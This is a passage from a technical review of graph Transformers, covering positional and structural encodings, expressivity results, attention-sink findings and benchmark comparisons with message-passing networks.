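Dwivedi and colleagues propose an encoding that has no sign to begin with. It imagines a walker who moves to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step. If $M = D^{-1}A$, then $M_{ij}$ is the probability of stepping from $i$ to $j$, and the encoding lists the probabilities of being back at the start after 1 to $k$ steps:

$$p_i = \left(M_{ii},\ (M^2)_{ii},\ \ldots,\ (M^k)_{ii}\right).$$

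From node 1 of the path, the walker has to go to node 2, and it then returns with probability 0.5. From node 2, the walker goes to node 1 half the time and always comes back. The other half of the time it goes to node 3 and comes back with probability 0.5. The two-step return probability for node 2 is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

| Node | Laplacian eigenvector | Eigenvector entry squared | Two-step return probability |
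|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −0.27 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.65 | 0.43 | 0.5 |

The two ends have the same return probabilities although they are three steps apart. This is typical of a structural encoding, a hint that describes the shape of the graph around a node rather than the node's position. *Recipe for a General, Powerful, Scalable Graph Transformer* (Rampášek, Galkin and colleagues, 2022) defines positional encodings as similar for nodes that are close together, and structural encodings as similar for nodes with similar surroundings. A structural encoding could help a model predict that the two ends of a symmetric molecule react alike, but it would not help an attention head find the nearer end.

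Ma, Lin and colleagues (2023) note in *Graph Inductive Biases in Transformers without Message Passing* that many encodings contain both positional and structural information, and that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. Longer walks make structural codes more specific. For example, a non-zero three-step return probability means that the node belongs to a triangle. Dwivedi and colleagues found that walks of up to 24 steps gave most atoms in ZINC, a collection of molecules, a unique code. But a unique code alone does not identify which other atoms are nearby.

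### Hints about pairs of nodes

Relative encodings describe pairs of nodes, so they can record that the two ends of the path are far apart without having to say which end is which. Graphormer's learned biases are one example. With $d(i,j)$ for the shortest-path distance, the score is

$$\text{score}_{ij} = Qh_i \cdot Kh_j + b_{d(i,j)}.$$

All layers share the same biases, and pairs with no path between them have a separate bias.

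Graphormer also adds a learned vector for each node's degree to that node's features. The degree is useful because attention computes averages, and the average over one neighbour is the same as the average over three identical ones. Given the degree, a model can multiply the average by it to recover the sum, which many message-passing networks use. For molecules, Graphormer also uses learned vectors to score each bond along the shortest path between two atoms, and adds the average of these scores to the attention score.

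Ma and colleagues give each pair more information than a distance. Their model, GRIT, starts from the probabilities of walking from $i$ to $j$ in 0 to $K-1$ steps:

$$P_{ij} = \left(I_{ij},\ M_{ij},\ (M^2)_{ij},\ \ldots,\ (M^{K-1})_{ij}\right).$$

For walks that start at node 1 of the path, with $K = 4$, the entries are as follows.

| Destination | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
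| Node 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Node 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Node 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Node 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The position of the first non-zero entry in each row gives the shortest-path distance from node 1, and node 1's own row contains its return probabilities. Ma and colleagues prove that a small network applied to these entries can approximate all distances up to $K-1$ and the weights for averaging or summing over neighbours. The entries also depend on how many turnings there are along the way. Walking from node 1 to node 3 in two steps has probability 0.5, but walking back has probability 0.25, because a walker leaving node 3 can take a wrong turn on the first step.

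GRIT updates its node-pair vectors in every layer, so training can change how the model uses the initial probabilities. It does not mask attention or restrict message passing to neighbours.

### Edges as tokens

Kim and colleagues leave the attention formula unchanged and put the edges into the input as extra tokens. Their model, TokenGT, gives each node $v$ an identifier $P_v$, a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. The token for node $v$ contains $(P_v, P_v)$, and the token for the edge between $u$ and $v$ contains $(P_u, P_v)$. Their dot products show which nodes belong to an edge:

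$$(P_u, P_v) \cdot (P_k, P_k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \text{ is } u \text{ or } v, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The path becomes seven tokens, four for nodes and three for edges. The token for edge 2–3 has a dot product of 1 with the tokens for nodes 2 and 3, and 0 with those for nodes 1 and 4. If the identifiers are random, the tokens for two neighbouring nodes don't initially show that they are neighbours, so information has to pass from one node to the edge in one layer and from the edge to the other node in the next. The identifiers can also be Laplacian eigenvectors, which worked better than random identifiers in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

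Random identifiers give the model the least help of the encodings described here. The input lists the edges, but the model has to learn that edges matter, what distance means, and that the choice of identifiers is irrelevant. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough heads, such a model can represent more functions of a graph than any standard message-passing network. The proof lets the attention scores grow without limit so that the softmax selects exactly the right tokens. It does not show that training finds weights that do this.

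A Transformer can also turn a bare list of edges into better coordinates. Cheng, Carin and Sra (2024), in *Graph Transformers Dream of Electric Flow*, show that it can compute Laplacian eigenvectors from the incidence matrix, which has a row for each node and a column for each edge. Each column contains −1 for one end of the edge and +1 for the other. On the path, the rows are

$$(-1, 0, 0),\quad (1, -1, 0),\quad (0, 1, -1),\quad (0, 0, 1).$$

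The dot product of two different rows is −1 if their nodes are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and the dot product of a row with itself is the node's degree. These dot products are the entries of $L$. Cheng and colleagues use a linear Transformer, which has no softmax, so an attention layer can multiply a list of node values by $L$ directly.

Repeating this operation produces eigenvectors. Suppose node 1 starts with the value 1 and the others with 0, and we subtract the mean from all four. We then repeatedly replace $x$ with $x - \tfrac{1}{4}Lx$, which moves each node's value towards its neighbours' values. The fast-varying patterns shrink fastest, and after ten steps, the values, rescaled to length 1, are within 0.002 of the eigenvector (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65). To find several eigenvectors at once, the model must also keep them at right angles to each other, and Cheng and colleagues prove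 that attention can do this.

A simplified Transformer can compute a graph's eigenvectors from its incidence matrix. Explicit weights for doing this are known, and in tests on random graphs the Transformer's results were accurate. Designers therefore don't have to supply the eigenvectors in advance, at least for this architecture. The model still does not discover the graph, because the incidence matrix lists every edge.

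### What the encodings let a Transformer distinguish

Researchers usually judge graph networks against the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a procedure for deciding whether two graphs differ in more than how their nodes are numbered. All nodes start with the same colour. In each round, every node gets a new colour based on its old colour and how many neighbours it has of each colour. If the two graphs ever have different numbers of nodes of some colour, the graphs are different.

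The test cannot tell a ring of six nodes from a pair of separate triangles, because every node in both graphs has two neighbours and so all the nodes keep matching colours. Flora and colleagues restate the known result that message-passing networks can distinguish exactly the same pairs of graphs as the test. The three-step return probability does separate this pair, since it is 0.25 in a triangle and 0 in the ring. Hints can therefore give a message-passing network information that it cannot work out from the edges by itself.

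A variant of the test describes Transformers with relative encodings. Each node's new colour depends on the colours of all nodes, paired with their encodings relative to that node. Without these encodings, every node receives the same collection of colours, so the test cannot distinguish graphs with the same number of nodes unless their node features differ.

With shortest-path distances, the variant can do everything the original test can, because distance 1 identifies the neighbours. Random-walk probabilities are stronger still. In an example from Ma and colleagues, they distinguish the graph of a dodecahedron from the Desargues graph, which distances cannot do. Both graphs have 20 nodes with three neighbours each. Whether an encoding describes single nodes or pairs matters less. *Comparing Graph Transformers via Positional Encodings* (Black, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proves that either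 kind can be converted into the other without losing the ability to distinguish different graphs.

These strengths partly depend on using the complete encoding. If a model uses all the eigenspaces, or about as many walk lengths as there are nodes, the two types of encoding are equally powerful and stronger than the basic test. But computing the complete encoding takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes, so most models keep only the first few eigenvectors or walk lengths. Flora and colleagues prove that a shortened set of eigenvectors can fail where the basic test succeeds.

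One of their examples replaces each node of the four-node path with a group of ten and connects each member to its counterpart in the next group. In one version, all ten members of a group are also connected to each other. In the other, each group is split into two halves of five, and each member is connected to every member of the opposite half but to none in its own. The four smallest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors are the same in both versions, because these eigenvectors are constant within each group. But nodes have ten or eleven neighbours in the first version and six or seven in the second, so the basic test separates the two graphs in its first round.

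Conversely, an encoding with many walk lengths can fail to distinguish some graphs that differ in a single eigenspace. Flora and colleagues therefore recommend mixing encoding types, and mixtures did better than any single type in their experiments. They also note that the basic test already distinguishes most graphs in many real-world benchmarks. For such data, greater power may matter more for computing a property the task depends on than for telling whole graphs apart.

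### Whether each node gets its own code

Another measure asks whether a node's code is enough to identify it. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Node Localization under Hybrid Graph Positional Encodings*, pick a node at random, reveal its code, and ask how often the best possible guess would be wrong:

$$\text{error} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct codes}}{\text{number of nodes}}.$$

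On the path, two-step return probabilities give two distinct codes for four nodes, so the error is 50%. The distance to node 1 gives four distinct codes and no error. The distance to node 2 gives three distinct codes (the values are 1, 0, 1, 2) and an error of 25%.

The encoding combines a node's distances to $k$ randomly chosen reference nodes with its squared entries in $m$ eigenvectors, rounded to steps of size $\eta$. In large random graphs where every node has the same number of neighbours, distances rarely exceed a constant multiple of $\log n$, so the encoding can produce at most about $(\log n)^k (2/\eta)^m$ codes. If this number is well below $n$, nearly every guess will be wrong, whatever network processes the codes.

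In experiments on such graphs with 500 to 4,000 nodes, reaching 10% error with distances alone took six reference nodes. With five finely rounded eigenvectors added, one reference node was enough. The same encoding did much worse on a DrugBank network of interactions between 1,684 drugs, where the error was 90% even with eight reference nodes and ten eigenvectors. The drugs are only about two interactions apart on average, so their distances take few different values. On a second drug network, with only 40 nodes, the error was 1.6%.

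Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in a follow-up, *Converse and Collision-Based Achievability for Node Localization*, that the error in identifying a node is at most $(n-1)$ times the probability that two random nodes share a code, so identification succeeds when shared codes are rare enough. They also tested the codes on the grammatical trees of sentences, where distances and eigenvectors together recovered the tree's shape better than either did alone.

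An encoding with high error can still be useful for prediction. If two atoms in a molecule are interchangeable, a model should usually predict the same properties for both, and identical codes guarantee this as long as the atoms' other features match. Unique codes matter more when the task depends on telling two similar nodes apart or on the distance between them.

### Hints in deep networks

Positional hints can also prevent oversmoothing, in which the vectors of different nodes become nearly identical after many layers. *Gaussian Process Limit Reveals Structural Benefits of Graph Transformers* (Ayday, Yang and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) analyses this in untrained networks with infinitely many heads and infinite width. The graph has two communities of equal size, with edges more likely within a community (probability $p$) than between communities (probability $q$). After $\ell$ layers, $x_\ell$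 is the similarity of node vectors within a community, and $y_\ell$ is the similarity between communities.

In a simplified graph convolutional network, which averages over neighbours with fixed weights, the relative difference between the two similarities shrinks by the same factor in every layer:

$$\frac{x_\ell - y_\ell}{x_\ell + y_\ell} = \left(\frac{p-q}{p+q}\right)^{2\ell} \frac{x_0 - y_0}{x_0 + y_0}.$$

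If $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.2$, the factor is 1/4, and after five layers only about a thousandth of the difference remains. In Graphormer, each layer mixes the positional encoding back in. If a share $\alpha$ comes from the previous layer and the encoding reflects the edge probabilities exactly, then

$$x_\ell = \alpha^\ell x_0 + (1-\alpha^\ell)\,p, \qquad y_\ell = \alpha^\ell y_0 + (1-\alpha^\ell)\,q.$$

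The communities stay distinct because the similarities approach $p$ and $q$. But with $\alpha = 0.5$, only 3% of the original node features' contribution remains after five layers. An uninformative encoding would let these communities merge, even with attention to all nodes. In Ayday and colleagues' experiments, Laplacian encodings resisted oversmoothing better than node degrees did.

Attention can help without a positional encoding if the communities are distinct enough. Edges within a community must be at least 3.7 times as likely as edges between communities, according to the formula for graph attention networks. All these results describe untrained networks, and training may find weights that behave differently.

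### When a hint becomes a constraint again

Many Graph Transformers combine positional hints with hard constraints on where information can flow. Dwivedi and Bresson add Laplacian eigenvectors to the input and mask attention so that each node attends only to its neighbours. They argue that sparse connections are a useful inductive bias and that full attention is impractical on graphs with millions of nodes.

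Relative encodings can also act as masks. *GraphiT* (2021) uses relative encodings derived from the Laplacian, partly to avoid the sign problem. *A Survey of Graph Transformers* (2025) describes two of them as attention masks, because the model multiplies the attention weights by a number for each pair of nodes. One is the matrix $(I - \gamma L)^s$, which corresponds to a random walk of $s$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.25$, $s = 1$ and equal content scores, node 1 of the path attends to the four nodes with weights of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, so the mask is a hard constraint that keeps node 1 from attending to the last two nodes.

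The other choice, $e^{-\beta L}$, describes heat spreading through the graph. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.52, 0.31, 0.12 and 0.04. Because every weight is positive, raising node 4's content score by 5, as in the earlier example, increases its share to 0.87. This encoding is therefore a hint, while the first choice, derived from the same Laplacian, is a constraint.

The constraint can also move into the encoder. Dwivedi and colleagues update their positional vectors by message passing between neighbours, even in versions of their model that attend to all nodes. In the version of SignNet that *Benchmarking Positional Encodings for GNNs and Graph Transformers* (2024) describes, a graph neural network processes the eigenvectors before the final encoding. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues study models whose whole encoder is a graph network, partly because such encoders transfer more reliably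 to larger graphs. One layer of the encoder computes

$$\Psi = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} H_k Z L^k\right),$$

where $Z$ contains the input values for the nodes, the matrices $H_k$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each multiplication by $L$ moves information along one edge, so a node's output depends only on nodes at most $K-1$ edges away. Training cannot extend this range.

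The attention layers still receive the output as a hint, but the whole model now contains a message-passing network, so good results would not show that attention had learned to do the same job. Fixed encodings have a milder version of this problem, since return probabilities are also computed by passing values along edges, though with weights that training cannot change.

Even Graphormer is close to message passing. *Shortest Path Networks for Graph Property Prediction* (2022) proves that it is a special case of a network that passes messages separately between nodes at each distance and also collects information from the whole graph. Each layer of Rampášek and colleagues' model runs message passing along the edges and attention among all nodes in parallel, then adds the results. Measuring how much attention contributes to such a model's performance requires an experiment that removes one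 of the two parts.

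## Graphs: whether Transformers recover and use the connections

There is good evidence that Transformers can learn to use a graph's edges when the input describes them, but very little evidence that they can work out which nodes are connected without being given the edges.

### Attention without the graph

In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), including Joshi, looked for a graph's edges in the attention weights of trained models. Each of their seven data sets is a single graph whose nodes the model has to sort into five to seven classes. In Cora and Citeseer, the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. Chameleon and Squirrel contain Wikipedia articles joined by hyperlinks, and Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin contain university web pages. The node features record which words appear in each text.

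The researchers trained four versions of the same small Transformer:

- The fixed version averages over neighbours with weights that depend only on the graph.
- The masked version learns its attention weights but allows attention only to neighbours.
- The biased version attends to every node and adds $1/d$ to the score of a node at shortest-path distance $d$.
- The unbiased version attends to every node and adds nothing.

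To compare attention with the graph, they averaged the weights over heads and multiplied the matrices of successive layers. They then kept the pairs with the largest weights, about as many as there were edges. The F1 score combines the share of kept pairs that are real edges with the share of real edges that were kept, and 100% means a perfect match. The table gives results for two layers and one head.

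| Data set | Edges within a class | Accuracy: fixed | Masked | Biased | Unbiased | F1: biased | F1: unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81% | 86% | 87% | 87% | 69% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Citeseer | 74% | 75% | 74% | 75% | 69% | 33.7% | 0.2% |
| Chameleon | 24% | 43% | 60% | 61% | 50% | 28.3% | 1.2% |
| Squirrel | 22% | 32% | 43% | 43% | 36% | 49.2% | 0.4% |
| Cornell | 13% | 60% | 64% | 63% | 72% | 43.5% | 1.3% |
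| Texas | 11% | 66% | 77% | 73% | 79% | 44.8% | 3.7% |
| Wisconsin | 20% | 71% | 77% | 76% | 80% | 41.9% | 1.1% |

Across all the models, which had one or two layers and one or two heads, F1 was below 4% for unbiased attention and ranged from 28% to 86% for biased attention.

The unbiased model did not recover the graph, but it had little chance to. In the paper's equation, its attention scores depend only on the node vectors, and El and colleagues describe no positional encoding, so the model never receives the edges. It could infer them only from the texts, for example if papers that cite each other use similar words. The experiment tests whether attention can discover a graph without hints, whereas Joshi claims that attention learns structure particularly well with them.

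F1 is also a harsh measure for such sparse graphs. Only about 0.14% of the possible pairs in Cora are edges, so a random choice of pairs would score about 0.14%. A model that learned to attend only to papers on the same topic, which would help classify them, could also score low. Cora has seven topics, so at least a seventh of all pairs share one, and a random choice among those pairs would score no more than about 0.8%. A model with a low F1 has therefore not recovered the citations, but it may have learned something relevant about which papers belong together.

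The biased model scores higher partly because its bias favours neighbours from the start. If all content scores were equal, neighbours would receive more attention than any other nodes, and keeping the largest weights would recover the edges almost perfectly. The scores of 28% to 86% therefore measure how much of the supplied structure survived training. El and colleagues found lower scores with two layers than with one, and attribute this to more complex patterns in deeper layers. Some of the drop may come from multiplying the attention matrices, because two steps of purely local attention already reach neighbours of neighbours.

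In the biased models with two layers, nodes also attended strongly to themselves, and the F1 score does not distinguish this from attention to neighbours. El and colleagues suggest that these models may rely mostly on each node's own features. As with the very local heads in image models, attention that stays close to a node may move little information between nodes.

The harm from the missing edges is clearer in the accuracies. On Cora, the unbiased model scored 18 points below the masked one, and it scored 69% with every combination of layers and heads. It was usually the most accurate model on the three university data sets. But the differences there are weak evidence, because those graphs have only 183 to 251 nodes, with 55 to 75 used for testing, and the standard deviations were 3 to 10 points.

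These experiments don't test the effect of scale, because the models had at most two layers of width 128 and training on Cora used the labels of about 1,080 papers in one graph.

### Reference nodes and attention sinks

When El and colleagues plotted the unbiased models' strongest attention weights, they saw vertical lines, meaning that nearly all nodes attended to the same few nodes. They call these few "reference nodes" and suggest that the models classify a node by comparing it with them. They did not test this by removing the reference nodes and remeasuring accuracy.

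Bismuth (2026) ran a test of this kind on molecules in *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*. Language models often direct much of their attention to the first token of a text even when it carries no meaning, a pattern called an attention sink. Bismuth counts an atom as a sink if it receives over 30% of a head's attention, averaged over all the attending atoms. To calculate the sink rate, Bismuth finds the largest share of a layer's heads that have the same sink in each molecule, averages that share over molecules, and takes the highest average of any layer.

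On ZINC molecules, which have about 23 atoms each, the sink rate was 9% for GRIT and 42% for GPS, a model by Rampášek and colleagues that combines message passing with attention. Small language models had sink rates of 95% to 100% on texts of the same length.

The difference between the two graph models comes mainly from how they compute attention scores. GPS uses the ordinary dot product, which can grow without limit as the attended node's vector gets longer. GRIT combines the two nodes' vectors with their pair encoding and limits the result. When Bismuth replaced only this formula with a dot product, GRIT's sink rate rose to 68%. Doubling the length of one atom's vector then made that atom a sink in up to 38.8% of heads, compared with at most 0.2% in the original GRIT.

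Bismuth tested whether the sinks matter by removing all attention to either the most-attended atom or a random atom and comparing the resulting errors. In the dot-product models, the error for the most-attended atom was only 1.00 to 1.22 times the error for a random atom. In GRIT it was about twice as large, although the estimate is uncertain (2.06 ± 0.79).

El and colleagues' models also use dot products, so their reference nodes may be sinks that contribute little to the predictions. Bismuth did not examine those models, and nodes in a citation graph might play a different role from atoms. But the result weakens any argument that treats a large attention weight as evidence that a model relies on that connection, even when the weight matches a true edge.

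The graph can also determine where attention goes. On a ring of identical atoms, a model that treats interchangeable nodes alike must spread its attention evenly, whatever its parameters, and Bismuth's models did so. Laplacian eigenvectors, whose signs are arbitrary, break this symmetry. A dot-product Transformer that used them put 99.9% of its attention on one atom of the ring, so an attention pattern can reflect arbitrary choices in the encoding.

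### Adding hints to a Transformer

The best evidence that hints help comes from comparing models that differ in little else. Kim and colleagues trained TokenGT, which represents both atoms and bonds as tokens, on PCQM4Mv2, a data set of 3.7 million molecules. The task is to predict an energy gap between two electron orbitals, in electronvolts.

Without identifiers to show which atoms each bond joins, the Transformer had an average error of 0.234. Random identifiers, which give the model only a list of connections, lowered the error to 0.096, and Laplacian eigenvectors lowered it to 0.091. The random identifiers therefore achieved 96% of the eigenvectors' improvement. With 3.7 million examples, a Transformer can evidently learn to use edges, as long as the input contains them.

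In TokenGT's lowest layers, some attention heads also became local, while others attended across the whole molecule. Most heads in deeper layers attended widely. This pattern appeared with both random identifiers and eigenvectors, and it matches the one in Vision Transformers trained on large data sets. The distances over which heads attended varied more with eigenvectors, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign of more diverse attention patterns.

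A smaller experiment tested whether attention can learn exact patterns of connection. Kim and colleagues trained a layer with 15 heads to reproduce 15 basic patterns on random graphs, such as attention from a node to its own edges. On new graphs, the error was 34.7 without identifiers and 0.011 with random node identifiers and labels that mark each token as a node or an edge. The layer was trained directly on the correct attention patterns, so the experiment does not show that it would learn the same patterns by predicting a molecule's energy.

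*Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* (Ma, Pal and colleagues, 2025) examines why ordinary Transformers had fallen behind specialised ones. Transformers usually rescale each token's vector to a standard length before each layer, but in a graph network a vector's length can carry information about how many neighbours or substructures a node has. The paper's model, PPGT, uses a rescaling step that can learn to preserve length. It also changes the attention score to reflect the distance between two vectors, so that long vectors do not automatically receive more attention.

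PPGT receives the same random-walk probabilities as GRIT but processes them differently. A small network transforms them before they enter the attention scores. Another learned term multiplies the attention weights after the softmax, so the model departs slightly from the plain Transformer in the paper's title. It has no message-passing layers.

The following table compares models on PCQM4Mv2. The message-passing network is a GIN, a standard design that sums over each node's neighbours. It has an extra node connected to all the others.

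| Model | Information about the graph | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Bonds without their end atoms | 48.5 million | 0.2340 |
| GIN with extra node | Message passing | 6.7 million | 0.1083 |
| TokenGT | Edges with random identifiers | 48.6 million | 0.0962 |
| TokenGT | Edges with Laplacian eigenvectors | 48.5 million | 0.0910 |
| Graphormer | Distances and bonds | 48.3 million | 0.0864 |
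| GRIT | Random-walk probabilities | 16.6 million | 0.0859 |
| GPS | Message passing and encodings | 19.4 million | 0.0858 |
| PPGT, small | Random-walk probabilities | 17.6 million | 0.0856 |
| PPGT, base | Random-walk probabilities | 86.8 million | 0.0840 |

With good hints, Transformers without message passing match the hybrid GPS. The differences among GRIT, GPS and the small PPGT are too small to rank them, especially since the PPGT result comes from a single run. All three beat the GIN by a much larger margin. The GIN has fewer parameters, but size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because a graph attention network with 55.2 million parameters did worse than a 6.7-million-parameter version.

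The same dependence on hints appears with much less data. Bismuth trained versions of GRIT on 12,000 ZINC molecules, where the task is to predict a chemical score. Without the graph or bond types, the error was 0.54 with either GRIT's scoring formula or a dot product. The dot-product version's error fell to 0.27 when it was given node encodings and a limited bias for each pair, and the complete GRIT reached 0.064. Access to the graph mattered most, but how the model used the hints also mattered.

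In other small experiments, the choice of hint made a large difference. In *Communicability-Inspired Positional Encoding (CIPE)*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested five encodings on a Transformer with no other source of graph structure. Their own encoding, CIPE, describes how heat would spread from each node, so the dot product of two nodes' encodings measures how well the graph connects them.

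| Encoding | IMDB-B | IMDB-M | PROTEINS | ENZYMES | QM9 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 33.3% | 74.9% | 34.7% | 0.0121 |
| Laplacian eigenvectors | 51.2% | 48.8% | 78.7% | 31.3% | 0.0103 |
| Return probabilities | 58.4% | 51.4% | 80.2% | 43.7% | 0.0089 |
| Cycle counts | 60.8% | 52.9% | 78.8% | 32.7% | 0.0104 |
| Heat-based structural encoding | 56.1% | 49.8% | 79.3% | 45.3% | 0.0089 |
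| CIPE | 74.2% | 54.1% | 82.2% | 60.9% | 0.0081 |

The two IMDB data sets are social networks with two and three classes and no node features. Without an encoding, the model's input has nothing to distinguish one node from another, so the model scores exactly at chance and more training could not help. ENZYMES is more informative because its nodes do have features. There, eigenvectors lowered accuracy compared with no encoding, while CIPE raised it by 26 points. An encoding can therefore contain plenty of information about the graph and still be hard for attention to use, at least with only 600 graphs.

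The BREC benchmark tests whether models can distinguish 400 pairs of graphs that look alike to simpler methods. Adding sines and cosines of the random-walk probabilities raised the number of pairs PPGT distinguished in the hardest category from 8 to 24 out of 100. The sines and cosines add no information about the graph, but they make small differences between probabilities easier for the network to detect. Of all 400 pairs, PPGT distinguished 234, GRIT 218 and Graphormer 79.

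### Removing message passing

GPS is a hybrid of attention and message passing, so the two can be compared directly. Rampášek and colleagues removed one part of the model at a time. The table shows errors for ZINC and a subset of PCQM4Mv2, and accuracies for CIFAR10 and MalNet-Tiny. In this version of CIFAR10, each photograph is a graph of small image regions. MalNet-Tiny contains graphs of function calls in software.

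| Version | ZINC error | PCQM4Mv2 subset error | CIFAR10 accuracy | MalNet-Tiny accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With message passing and attention | 0.070 | 0.116 | 72.3% | 92.6–93.5% |
| No attention | 0.070 | 0.121 | 70.0% | 92.2% |
| No message passing | 0.217 | 0.329 | 68.9% | 73.9% |
| No encodings | 0.113 | 0.136 | 71.5% | 92.6% |

Removing message passing hurt performance far more than removing attention on the two molecular data sets and on MalNet-Tiny. On ZINC, attention made no difference. Rampášek and colleagues expected this because the ZINC score depends on counts of small local structures, so long-range attention has nothing to add.

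However, the test overstates how badly attention performs without message passing. In GPS, only the message-passing layers receive information about the edges, such as bond types, so removing those layers also removes that information. GRIT and PPGT give attention direct information about pairs of nodes, and they reached errors of 0.059 and 0.057 on ZINC without message passing. The gap in the GPS experiment therefore does not show a general limit of attention.

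On the PCQM4Mv2 subset, GPS without attention was only 5% worse than the full model. A good message-passing network with encodings may therefore come much closer to the Transformers than the GIN's result on the full data set suggests.

Rampášek and colleagues suggest that message passing may be necessary because graph data sets are still small, and that much larger ones could change this, which is close to Joshi's claim about scale. They point to Graphormer, which performed well on the full PCQM4Mv2 without message passing. But Graphormer also has biases for distances and bonds, which the reduced GPS lacks, so the comparison does not show that the larger data set made the difference.

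### Better-tuned graph networks

Many reports of Transformers beating message-passing networks relied on weak baselines, as had happened earlier with images. In *Where Did the Gap Go?*, Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023) repeated comparisons on the Long Range Graph Benchmark, a set of tasks meant to require information from distant nodes. Two of the tasks concern peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, and two others involve labeling regions of photographs. They tuned three message-passing networks and GPS under the same 500,000-parameter limit.

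| Task | Best message-passing result: before | After | GPS: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptide function (precision) | 0.607 | 0.686 | 0.654 | 0.653 |
| Peptide structure (error) | 0.336 | 0.246 | 0.250 | 0.251 |
| PascalVOC image regions (F1) | 0.287 | 0.388 | 0.375 | 0.444 |
| COCO image regions (F1) | 0.264 | 0.292 | 0.341 | 0.388 |

After tuning, all three message-passing networks beat GPS on both peptide tasks. The main change was to replace the single linear layer that turned the network's output into a prediction with a two-layer network, which closed nearly the whole gap on peptide structure. So the earlier advantage of Transformers on this task had little to do with attention between distant atoms.

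GPS kept a clear lead on the image tasks. It combines message passing with global attention, so this lead suggests that global attention helps on those tasks. PPGT, which has no message passing, later scored 0.464 on PascalVOC, so a model can keep the advantage without it. On peptide structure, PPGT's error was 0.245, practically the same as the tuned graph convolutional network's 0.246.

A fifth task is to predict which atoms that are far apart in the molecular graph are close together in space. The ranking of models depended on how the evaluation treated pairs that should not count, such as an atom paired with itself. GPS led slightly under one rule but not under two others.

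A difference between models on a "long-range" task is hard to interpret if nobody has checked that the task requires distant information. Tönshoff and colleagues say the peptide results could mean either that the tasks don't require long-range interactions or that Transformers are no better at using them. In *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmark scores alone are unreliable and propose a formal measure of the range over which nodes interact.

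Tuning also changed the results for node classification. Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, tested three older graph networks on 18 data sets with up to 2.4 million nodes. They varied standard choices such as the number of layers, normalisation, random deletion of features during training, and skip connections. They also retrained the Graph Transformers with the same range of settings. The older networks matched or beat the Transformers on 17 of the 18.

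On Cora, for example, tuning raised a graph convolutional network from 81.6% to 85.1%, while the best retrained Transformer reached 84.8%. On Computer, a network of products bought together, the convolutional network rose from 89.7% to 94.0%, compared with 93.8% for the best Transformer. The leads are often smaller than the variation between runs, so the results suggest a tie more than an advantage for message passing.

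They also provide little evidence about plain Transformers. Luo and colleagues note that many leading Graph Transformers for these tasks rely, explicitly or implicitly, on graph networks to process local information. Attention among all pairs of 2.4 million nodes would be impractical anyway. When Ma and colleagues applied PPGT to ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers, they first extracted a neighbourhood around each paper by following its edges outward. PPGT reached 72.5%, compared with 71.7% for a basic graph convolutional network. But the extraction step strictly limits what each prediction can use, so this result does not show that attention had learned to find the relevant part of the graph.

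### When the graph misleads

Built-in connections can also hurt performance. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, studied tasks in which the best prediction ignores the edges. Many graph networks can do this by giving zero weight to messages from neighbouring nodes, but the researchers found that trained networks tend to use the edges anyway. They also proved that networks trained by gradient descent may not learn to ignore the edges even with unlimited data. The problem was smaller on graphs whose nodes all have the same number of neighbours.

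A graph network may fail to learn to ignore a useless connection, which is the opposite of the difficulty a Transformer may have in learning useful ones. More data may not fix the graph network's problem, and this gives some support to supplying graph structure as a hint rather than a constraint.

El and colleagues' results on university web pages fit this concern. Only 11% to 20% of the links join pages of the same class, so averaging over neighbours mixes in misleading information. With one layer, the fixed averaging model scored 71% on Texas and 76% on Wisconsin. A second layer lowered these scores to 66% and 71%, while the unbiased Transformer scored 79% and 80%. The test sets are the same small ones as before, so the exact differences deserve little weight.

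However, Luo and colleagues found that skip connections can considerably improve graph networks when neighbours tend to belong to different classes, so the harm is not inevitable. These networks still have a fixed set of neighbours, but they depend less on them.

### The size of the experiments

The largest of these experiments use the 3.7 million molecules of PCQM4Mv2 and models with up to about 90 million parameters. PCQM4Mv2 has more molecules than ImageNet has images, but only about 1% as many examples as JFT-300M. Node classification data sets offer even less variety because each usually consists of one graph. Even if that graph has two million nodes and many labels, the model trains on only one overall pattern of connections.

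Some evidence suggests that less constrained models could benefit from training on more molecules. Graphormer fitted its PCQM4Mv2 training data much more closely than the medium-sized GPS did, but predicted new molecules no better. Graphormer's error was 0.035 on training molecules and 0.086 on new ones, while GPS's errors were 0.073 and 0.086. Graphormer also has 2.5 times as many parameters, which may partly explain the closer fit.

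None of these experiments varies scale and hints together. Kim and colleagues changed the hints but kept the data and model size the same. Ma and colleagues increased PPGT from 17.6 million to 86.8 million parameters with the same data and hints, and the error fell by only 2%. To test Joshi's claim, researchers could train TokenGT with random identifiers and with eigenvectors on, say, 40,000, 400,000 and 3.7 million molecules. If the gap in error shrank steadily as the data grew, more data would be replacing the information that the eigenvectors supply. Existing results cover only the largest size, where the eigenvectors still lower the error by about 5%.

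## Molecules: a Transformer given only atomic coordinates

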